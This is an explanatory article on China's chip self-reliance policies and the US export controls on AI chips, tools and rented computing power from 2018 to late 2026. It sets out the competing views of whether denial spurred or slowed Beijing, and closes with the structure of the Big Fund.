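# China's self-reliance policies in response to US chip and AI technology controls

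## The US restrictions and the Chinese plans that preceded them

The Chinese government's semiconductor self-reliance policies aim to replace foreign chips, and the foreign machines and software used to design and make them, with Chinese ones. They include state investment funds, tax relief, local subsidies, pressure on companies to buy domestic products, public computing networks and the recruitment of engineers. The main plans date from 2014 and 2015. Since 2018, and far more broadly since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools that make them. On 19 November 2026, it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

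Observers disagree about whether US restrictions turned a long-standing Chinese industrial plan into a crash program, meaning a state effort with a fixed goal and deadline, central command and little regard for cost. They also disagree about how well Beijing has spent the money. Assessing either question requires some knowledge of how chips are made, what Washington cut off and when, and what China already planned to do.

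### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train AI models and to run them once trained, which is called inference. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series. AI models need enormous numbers of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones.

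Engineers first design a chip using specialised software, known as electronic design automation, to arrange tens of billions of transistors and test the layout before manufacturing. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest and most advanced foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in China. Foundries label each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation.

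Lithography is the hardest step inside the foundry. A machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government licensed such an export in 2018, but let the licence lapse in 2019 under US pressure.

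SMIC therefore prints its finest layers with DUV machines in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so more chips on every wafer fail. SMIC has still produced 7-nanometre smartphone and AI chips for Huawei this way, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018, and MERICS puts SMIC roughly five years behind. That figure compares when the two firms first reached 7 nanometres, and TSMC has since advanced several more generations.

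A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay by stacking memory chips, connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and placing the stack right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base, usually a thin slab of silicon with its own wiring. Operators then link thousands of finished accelerators into a cluster, and programmers need software to divide the work among them. Most AI developers learned on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Code tuned for CUDA needs rewriting, and often extensive fixes, before it runs well on a Huawei chip.

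China depends on foreign suppliers to some degree at every step, though very unevenly:

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Position of Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean and others cover parts of the work, mostly for older nodes |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung | SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon and Canon in DUV | SMIC began testing a domestic DUV machine in 2025 |
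| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | Naura and AMEC compete in etching and deposition; inspection is weaker |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT makes mainly conventional memory |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Strong in standard packaging, behind in the advanced kind |
| Programming software | Nvidia | Huawei's CANN, with far fewer users |

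According to MERICS, China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mostly through CXMT. However, the growth came in mature products, not the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI accelerators need.

### From ZTE to the rules of 2024

The first shock came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE for seven years. ZTE had already settled a case over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and BIS found that it had then lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations. The US lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

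Huawei was a larger target. In May 2019 BIS put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that American firms need a licence to supply. According to MERICS, 33 of Huawei's 92 core suppliers were in the United States. Huawei could still have its own designs manufactured in Taiwan, so in May 2020 BIS applied a "foreign direct product rule" to it. Such a rule extends US control to goods made abroad with American technology or tools, and practically every advanced foundry uses such tools. BIS tightened the rule in August, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

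The earlier restrictions targeted named companies, but the rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They required a licence to send China any chip above set thresholds for both calculating speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. They also covered equipment for Chinese factories making advanced memory or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and barred American citizens and residents from supporting such factories without permission. Japan and the Netherlands added equipment controls in 2023.

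Nvidia responded by slowing the interconnect on its best chips and selling the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the interconnect test. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, and a second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, covered some smaller ones.

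The same round of rules covered Chinese companies outside China. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which includes China. The requirement applies wherever the firm itself is located, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS also added two Chinese accelerator designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, so foundries now needed a licence to supply them with chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

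In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule restricted sales of HBM to China for the first time and covered more types of chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States. BIS also added 140 entities to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers, so controls that had begun with finished chips now extended to the suppliers China would need to make its own.

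### The H20 and the H200

In 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls and then relaxed them. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 was well under the 2023 limit but whose fast memory made it useful for inference. In April the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which halted sales and led the company to announce a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it emerged that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

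In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip with a TPP of about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse license applications for such chips. It now considers them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

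The conditions limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American customers, and exports may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips pass through the United States and incur a 25% US tariff on their way to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes.

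US export approvals are a poor guide to how much American computing power China received in 2026. Companies applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which draws on licence records that a congressional committee released. In July, the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales later picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, AsiaOne reported. On 17 November, however, the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. By then Beijing was also limiting H200 imports.

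### The rule of November 2026

The restrictions left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not freely buy the best chips, even for a subsidiary in Malaysia, could still rent them from someone else's data center there. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

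The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that exemption sharply. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took legal effect on publication, 19 November, while the public may still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Its origin is unusual. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a thing. (The text speaks of "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

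The longest of its three parts covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. That is roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Clusters for training leading models hold tens of thousands of such chips, so the limit allows little beyond modest commercial use.

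Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Data centers that share resources and balance their workloads as one system count together, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting work among several sites. Operators also need a licence to take on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. The rule still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the effect on Chinese firms depends heavily on how many it grants.

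How the law applied in the past is also disputed. Wiley reads the old opinions as having left remote access open, but Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese customers. The dispute matters to operators who relied on the old opinions.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them (monthly, according to Stan). American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia fairly easily, unlike Malaysian or Singaporean ones. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower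 standing in the US export control system.

The remaining part of the US controls restricts Chinese access to AI chips through foreign foundries. In 2024, chips that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer, Sophgo, turned up in Huawei accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires foundries to presume that any logic chip they make at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

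There were three ways to do so, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean electronics newspaper. The designer could hold approved or authorized status with the US government. If it didn't, the foundry itself could verify the chip, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could package it and confirm that it had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Smaller design firms without official status relied on these last two routes. The November rule leaves only official status for designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in any of the five newly listed countries.

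According to the Korean account, the rule is meant to stop Chinese owners from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. But the presumption covers logic chips in general at these nodes, so a Chinese company that designs chips quite different from AI accelerators may now also need a licence to use TSMC or Samsung. The rule may well send such companies to SMIC, the obvious alternative.

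In the same document, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in the last days of the Biden administration and never enforced.

### What China had planned before denial

In 2013 China spent about $230 billion on imported chips, more than it spent on crude oil. The State Council, China's cabinet, responded in June 2014 with its Guidelines for the Promotion of the National Integrated Circuit Industry. The guidelines set targets of more than 350 billion yuan in industry revenue in 2015 and growth of more than 20% a year up to 2020. They also aimed for Chinese factories to mass-produce chips at 16 or 14 nanometres by 2020, and for the main parts of the supply chain to reach an advanced international level by 2030. To support these goals, they created a leading group of senior officials and a national investment fund, now known as the first phase of the Big Fund.

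China met or nearly met the measurable goals. The China Semiconductor Industry Association put industry revenue at about 361 billion yuan in 2015 and 885 billion in 2020, an average increase of just under 20% a year. SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, though with a great deal of foreign equipment. The guidelines called for domestic production at a given node but did not require all the equipment to be Chinese.

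Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in May 2015, was broader. It covered ten sectors, from aircraft to medical devices, and the first was information technology, including chips. The plan said that China should be able to secure for itself 40% of its "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020 and 70% by 2025. These targets applied across manufacturing, though Western accounts often present them as chip targets. A technical roadmap that followed the plan gave a separate figure for chips, with local output meeting 49% of domestic demand in 2020.

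Chip production fell far short of both targets. The market research firm IC Insights calculated in 2021 that factories in China supplied 15.9% of the country's chip market by value in 2020, and it expected only 19.4% in 2025. Much of that output came from the Chinese plants of foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Companies with headquarters in China supplied 5.9%. These figures cover only chips, so they cannot show whether China met the wider target for components and materials. MERICS notes that chip exports passed 1 trillion yuan for the first time in 2024, but imports were still twice as large.

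China's chip fund, production targets and aim of replacing imports all existed at least three years before the ZTE ban, so US restrictions cannot have created the goal of self-reliance. American officials cited Made in China 2025 as a grievance when they opened the trade war in 2018. Chinese officials soon stopped using the name in public, but its aims carried over into later plans, including the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The restrictions may have changed the urgency of the goal, its budget and the willingness of Chinese companies to go along. Before 2018, a phone maker or a foundry had little commercial reason to choose a Chinese supplier over a better foreign one.

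Several bodies share the decisions. The highest is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in March 2023 to direct national technology policy. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Party's Politburo Standing Committee, has headed the commission, and the Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its working office. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investment projects and helps decide which chip companies qualify for tax relief. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises the industry day to day and led the drafting of Made in China 2025. The Ministry of Finance sets the tax relief and is the largest shareholder in the Big Fund. Provincial and city governments provide much of the money for individual factories and want them built locally.

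## Three accounts of Beijing's response

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted anything. They disagree about how that effort was affected by US controls, which keep advanced chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power from Chinese users. One camp thinks the controls turned a half-hearted plan into a serious one. Another thinks the plan was already serious and the controls have held it back. A third thinks both camps overrate Washington's influence, because Beijing is running its usual industrial policy with more money and still buys American chips when it has to.

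Most participants in this debate are arguing about whether the United States should sell chips to China, and they tend to describe Chinese policy in ways that support their answer.

### Denial as a spur

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known critic of the controls. On 21 May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development", as Semafor reported. He said companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips will use the "second best". According to DW, Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had by then fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%.

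The mechanism depends heavily on how difficult it is to leave Nvidia's CUDA software. One researcher estimated that moving to Huawei's Ascend chips adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). No company would accept that voluntarily just to help Huawei improve, but denial forces many companies to switch at once. Huawei then has revenue for its next design, and its new customers' programmers find and fix faults in its software, which makes the move easier for later customers. Denial also gives ministries a security argument for spending that might otherwise look like a subsidy for a worse product.

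Several people outside Nvidia make the same case. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. A December commentary in Fortune (2025) says the controls made chips a matter of national pride and prompted a wave of investment inside China. Castellano (2026) writes in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the restrictions may be giving Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, "the one thing subsidies never could". In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026), Mueller points out that Chinese companies were willing customers and writes that cutting them off "will only help the CCP achieve the self-sufficiency it wants".

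Huang has repeated the argument since. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build scale and develop its technical standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. His position leaves room for some restrictions. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

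Huang has an obvious interest in this argument, having valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025. His credibility also suffered in November 2026, after reports of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. Huang told the Senate that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her sensitive information. In The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that the reports had discredited his case, whether or not it was right, but they have no bearing on whether the mechanism works.

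If the argument is right, Chinese spending and orders for domestic chips should have jumped soon after the main restrictions, especially for the products that Washington cut off. The argument would be weaker if spending was already on course for today's level before 2018, or if officials were pressing companies to drop foreign AI chips that they could still buy.

Chinese behaviour since Washington relaxed the controls in 2025 is harder to interpret. Huang has said that the Communist Party wants an "open market" and that he takes its leaders at their word, a claim that an article in the Washington Examiner disputes. If he were right, Chinese purchases should have recovered once Washington allowed them. But denial may have had a lasting effect. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a note on the 2025 decision to license Nvidia's H20, says that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's self-reliance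 drive and that keeping China dependent on American technology no longer fits what Beijing wants. On that view, denial could have started the push even if China refused to buy in 2025, because a buyer who has lost a supplier once has good reason not to depend on it again.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, reaches Huang's conclusion from a different premise. Bolt reported his argument in *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be a Gift to Beijing* (2026). Luckey argues that withholding Nvidia's chips helps Beijing's domestic chip plans because the Chinese government does not want its companies to have Nvidia's chips. This may be a good reason to sell, but it gives little support to the claim that Washington provoked China's self-reliance, because Luckey treats self-reliance as Beijing's own choice.

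### Denial as a brake

Defenders of the controls judge them by a different test. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, wrote that export controls were "never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely". The controls were meant to prolong an American advantage during a critical period of AI development. By that standard, the fact that Huawei sells AI chips proves little without knowing how many it can make, how good they are, and how much later they arrive than they would have without the controls.

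The historical part of the case is strong, since China's chip fund and production targets date from 2014 and 2015. *China's aim to surpass US technological power* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, treats self-reliance as one of Beijing's own strategic objectives, alongside export growth and military strength. It adds that China wants to neutralise the leverage the United States and its allies have exercised through export controls. So even an account that starts from Beijing's ambitions treats the controls as part of the motive.

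Seth reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) that in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 27 July, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, called for slower AI development to leave time for safety work, without sacrificing the American lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, and Mueller accuses big American companies of lobbying for controls to protect themselves from foreign competition.

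Many defenders of the controls focus on total computing power. According to an article in Just Security, selling chips cannot trap China in the American ecosystem because Beijing intends to leave it anyway, and in the meantime the chips add to what Chinese developers can do. The Washington Examiner article uses the example of the B30A, a chip that Nvidia designed for China. It is weaker than Nvidia's best chips but would be far more powerful than any widely available from Chinese makers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. According to a piece in The American Conservative, China is adding energy supply faster than the United States, so controls on chips and equipment are the main obstacle to its taking the lead.

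The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because withholding chips has different effects from withholding chipmaking tools. An Nvidia chip competes with a Huawei chip, so withholding it gives Huawei a customer. An ASML lithography machine would help make Huawei's chips, so withholding it limits what SMIC can make for Huawei, though it also gives a customer to Chinese toolmakers, who are further behind. Huang's complaint is about chips, while Amodei wants to withhold both. It is consistent to think that the chip controls gave Huawei its customers and that the equipment controls kept it from supplying them.

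If denial has mainly slowed China down, then Chinese producers should be stuck at the steps where foreign tools or parts are hardest to replace, chiefly lithography and HBM, and do much better where they can still buy what they need. Chinese companies should also try every route to American chips, legal or illegal. If China caught up as quickly in the restricted steps as in the others, that would count against this account. Some versions risk becoming impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that any Chinese advance would have come sooner without the controls. Critics can likewise say that today's shortage is temporary.

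The two positions can come close, as they do in the work of Jianli Yang, a Chinese dissident who lives in the United States. Yang (2025) describes China's chip strategy as self-reliance and calls for a total export ban. But in a separate article, Yang and Tong warn that a total embargo could speed up China's drive for independence, and recommend allowing some carefully monitored exports.

### Beijing as a hedger

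The third view begins with a conflict between two of China's goals. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND, an American research organisation, told the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that China wants both the best chips and domestic ones. "Those two goals are in conflict with one another," he said. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Thrown Out of China* (2025) repeats the remark. Goodrich also co-wrote *Full Stack*, RAND's 2025 study of China's AI industrial policy, which describes state support at every layer from chips to applications.

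Jeff M. Smith of the Heritage Foundation, who also co-wrote the defence of the controls quoted above, gives the fullest version in a commentary published in The National Interest in late November 2026 and by Heritage on 3 December. Smith argues that Luckey is only half right, because China wants Nvidia out, but not yet. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarises his argument that Huawei wants Beijing to block American chips so that Chinese companies have to buy its own, while Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which build AI models, urgently need Nvidia's. The government has therefore repeatedly blocked and then allowed Nvidia imports since mid-2025. It largely reserves the domestic market for Huawei and for inference, while companies obtain Nvidia chips for training through limited legal purchases, smuggling and rented data centres abroad.

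The commentary cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China, with 18% coming from legal purchases, 22% from smuggling and 23% from overseas leases. The smuggled share is the hardest to measure. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that smuggled chips provided about a third of the country's total through 2025, or some 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips).

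Smith points to traders in Shenzhen who openly advertise restricted servers and to universities that have bought them through official procurement, and finds it hard to believe that this goes against the Party's wishes. Smith is inferring those wishes from the government's tolerance of smuggling, which does not necessarily mean that the government organises it. Stronger evidence comes from the New York Times, which reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, under a unit reporting directly to the minister.

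Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, gives a reason to doubt that Beijing could run a crash program even if it wanted one. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan, she says that the controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it already has. She writes that high-end chip manufacturing is now an engineering problem, and "there is little more the state can do to accelerate R&D timelines". A government can, however, coordinate data centers directly. In Schaefer's account, the controls do affect policy, but they encourage more efficient use of hardware, which is close to the opposite of a crash program.

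A hedging government would press hardest for domestic chips where they already work well enough, as in inference, and make exceptions for training. It would loosen its rules when supplies ran short. It would also rely on tools it has used since 2014, such as investment funds and tax relief. Evidence against this reading would include a ban on Nvidia that Beijing maintained while China's leading labs visibly fell behind, or a fixed deadline backed by a central authority with the power to override ministries and provinces.

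Beijing's hedging can support arguments both for and against tighter US controls. Rhodium's observation that Beijing will not remain dependent on American chips weakens the case for selling them, and Smith concludes that the United States should close the remaining routes. A critic of the controls could reply that closing those routes would remove the exceptions that still keep Chinese labs on Nvidia's platform.

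### What Chinese officials and executives say

Chinese officials present the policy as a response to American coercion. The Standard's *Nvidia says US export controls on AI chips to China* reported that in May 2025 Beijing told Washington to "immediately correct its wrongdoings". After the remote-access rule of November 2026, China condemned economic coercion and warned of countermeasures. Smith reads the protest as a sign that Washington had blocked a channel Beijing needed. Smith may be right, but the protest is weak evidence because Beijing routinely objects to American controls of every kind.

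Huo Jianguo, a former head of the Commerce Ministry's research academy, stresses that American supply is unreliable. In the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), he says of the controls that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses", and that Chinese companies can turn to domestic chips where these already meet their needs. Three days later, the same newspaper's *How the US uses chip curbs* (2026), by Hu and Liu, called the American measures "doomed to fail". Such statements are weak evidence that denial backfires, because Beijing gains if Americans believe it does.

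In the first of these articles, the analyst Chen Jing said that existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to 12 months, and that domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks. Training the next generation of models is harder because thousands or tens of thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Chen also expects, much as Huang argues, that Nvidia's advantage from CUDA will weaken once developers have adapted their software to Chinese hardware.

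Executives' statements tend to differ depending on whether their companies sell chips or buy them. Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told state media in June 2025 that the company's chips were one generation behind Nvidia's but that it was finding workarounds. In September 2026 Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough AI chips to meet domestic demand. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said after the November rule that the shrinking supply of computing power could delay the training of next-generation models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The buyers' complaints support the view that denial slows Chinese AI developers, but they do not show whether it also speeds up Chinese chipmakers.

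### Where the accounts part

| Point in dispute | Denial as a spur | Denial as a brake | Beijing as a hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Spending and domestic orders jump after US restrictions | They follow plans made in 2014 and 2015 | Pressure on buyers rises and falls with supply |
| Scale | Far beyond the earlier plans | Large with or without denial | Larger, through the same funds and subsidies |
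| Who is shutting Nvidia out | Washington | Beijing would do it anyway once it could | Both, with Beijing making exceptions |
| What China produced | Competitive chips, sooner than otherwise | Too few, because of missing tools and memory | Enough for much inference, too little for training |
| What would have happened without denial | Most companies would have stayed with Nvidia | China would have had better tools and more computing power | Much the same policy, with less urgency and more imports |

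Accounts differ on when denial began. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dates the turning point in Chinese policy to the ZTE ban of April 2018, while many American arguments start from October 2022. A surge of spending in 2019 would support the idea that denial spurred China's push for self-reliance if denial began in 2018, but undermine it if denial began in 2022. Such a surge could also reflect an ordinary five-year funding cycle, since the three phases of the national chip fund date from 2014, 2019 and 2024.

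The AI boom could also explain any increase in scale. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that Beijing drafted its previous five-year plan before the broad US controls and before generative AI became the main field of technological competition. These two developments came within a few years of each other, so a bigger budget for chips could reflect either. Governments that faced no US controls also spent more on computing in those years.

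Washington and Beijing have each blocked Nvidia's chip sales to China at different times. Fortune (2025) reported that after Washington resumed licensing in August 2025, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed to meet American rules. Nvidia said in a 2026 financial filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200 products its licences covered. The dispute is over whether Beijing would have acted this way if Washington had never cut off supplies.

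US controls could mean fewer Chinese chips now and better ones later, and output figures for a single year cannot separate those effects. The trend in the gap between Chinese and foreign producers is more useful, particularly if it differs between restricted and unrestricted products.

We can't observe how China would have acted without the US controls. Electric cars offer a rough comparison, since Beijing supported them heavily for years without any foreign cutoff, but car buyers were not tied to a foreign supplier the way AI labs are tied to CUDA. HBM is a closer comparison because Washington did not restrict its sale to China until December 2024. A sharp rise in Chinese investment in HBM after that date would suggest that the controls caused it, while a steady rise that began well before would not. However, Chinese companies expected the ban and stockpiled HBM for months beforehand, so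 this comparison is also imperfect.

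## The third national chip fund

Beijing registered Big Fund III, the third phase of its national chip fund, in May 2024. Observers agree that it is the largest phase so far but disagree about what else changed. Lim's *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024) treats it as an expansion, with the quotation "The size of the fundraising speaks for itself" in its headline. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), drawing on the Chinese trade site ijiwei, describes a shift in targets from chip factories to packaging, equipment and AI chips.

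If money flows much faster than before, that would support the view that US controls spurred Beijing to spend. If it flows at roughly the old rate but goes to the products Washington restricted, the controls have mostly changed what Beijing buys.

### How the fund works

The Big Fund consists of three companies, one for each phase, with separate shareholders, capital and lifespans. They buy shares in chip companies, usually minority stakes. A company that sells new shares to the fund does not have to repay the money, and the fund recovers its investment through dividends or by selling the shares later. The American CHIPS Act instead provides $39 billion for grants and $75 billion for loans and guarantees, according to *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024).

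The fund also attracts other investors. According to Huanqiu's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立* (2024), an article on a state-run news site, phase I drew in more than 500 billion yuan from local funds and private equity, and phase II drew in nearly 600 billion. That is about 3.6 yuan of outside money for each yuan of phase I and 2.9 for phase II. These ratios probably overstate the fund's influence, because much of the outside money came from city and provincial chip funds that might have invested anyway.

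Big Fund III has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), which is the amount its shareholders have promised to pay. Chinese documents count large sums in units of 100 million, which has led some English accounts to misstate the fund's size by a factor of ten. Six large state banks promised 114 billion yuan of the total and told investors in May 2024 that they expected to pay within ten years. The fund discloses very little, and outsiders do not know how much it has received.

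All 19 of the fund's shareholders are state-owned. The Ministry of Finance is the largest with 17.44%, and China Development Bank Capital holds 10.47%, according to TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). Those shares equal 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. Six banks that had not invested directly in the earlier phases together hold about a third.

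*China's 'Big Fund III' Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, notes that phase III has fewer local state investors than before and links this to more centralized planning. Investment firms owned by Beijing and Shenzhen still contributed, as did Shanghai Guosheng Group. The commentary also points out that the investors want returns while chip manufacturers struggle to make a profit. This expectation of returns is some evidence against calling the fund a crash program.

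Each phase of the fund must eventually sell its investments. Phase I's plan allowed about five years for investing and five for collecting returns, with a possible five-year extension. Phase III's registration runs to 2039.

### From factories to bottlenecks

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year founded | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Capital, billion yuan | 138.72 | 204.15 | 344 |
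| Increase over previous phase | – | 47% | 69% |
| Main targets | Factories, plus leading companies at other steps | Factories and memory, with more attention to suppliers | Packaging, equipment and materials, AI chips and AI companies |
| Activity in 2026 | Selling | Investing and selling | Investing |

The capital figures for the first two phases come from China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a summary of a Caixin report. Gao writes that Beijing more than doubled the fund in 2019, but uses a baseline of roughly 100 billion yuan of investable capital, less than phase I eventually raised.

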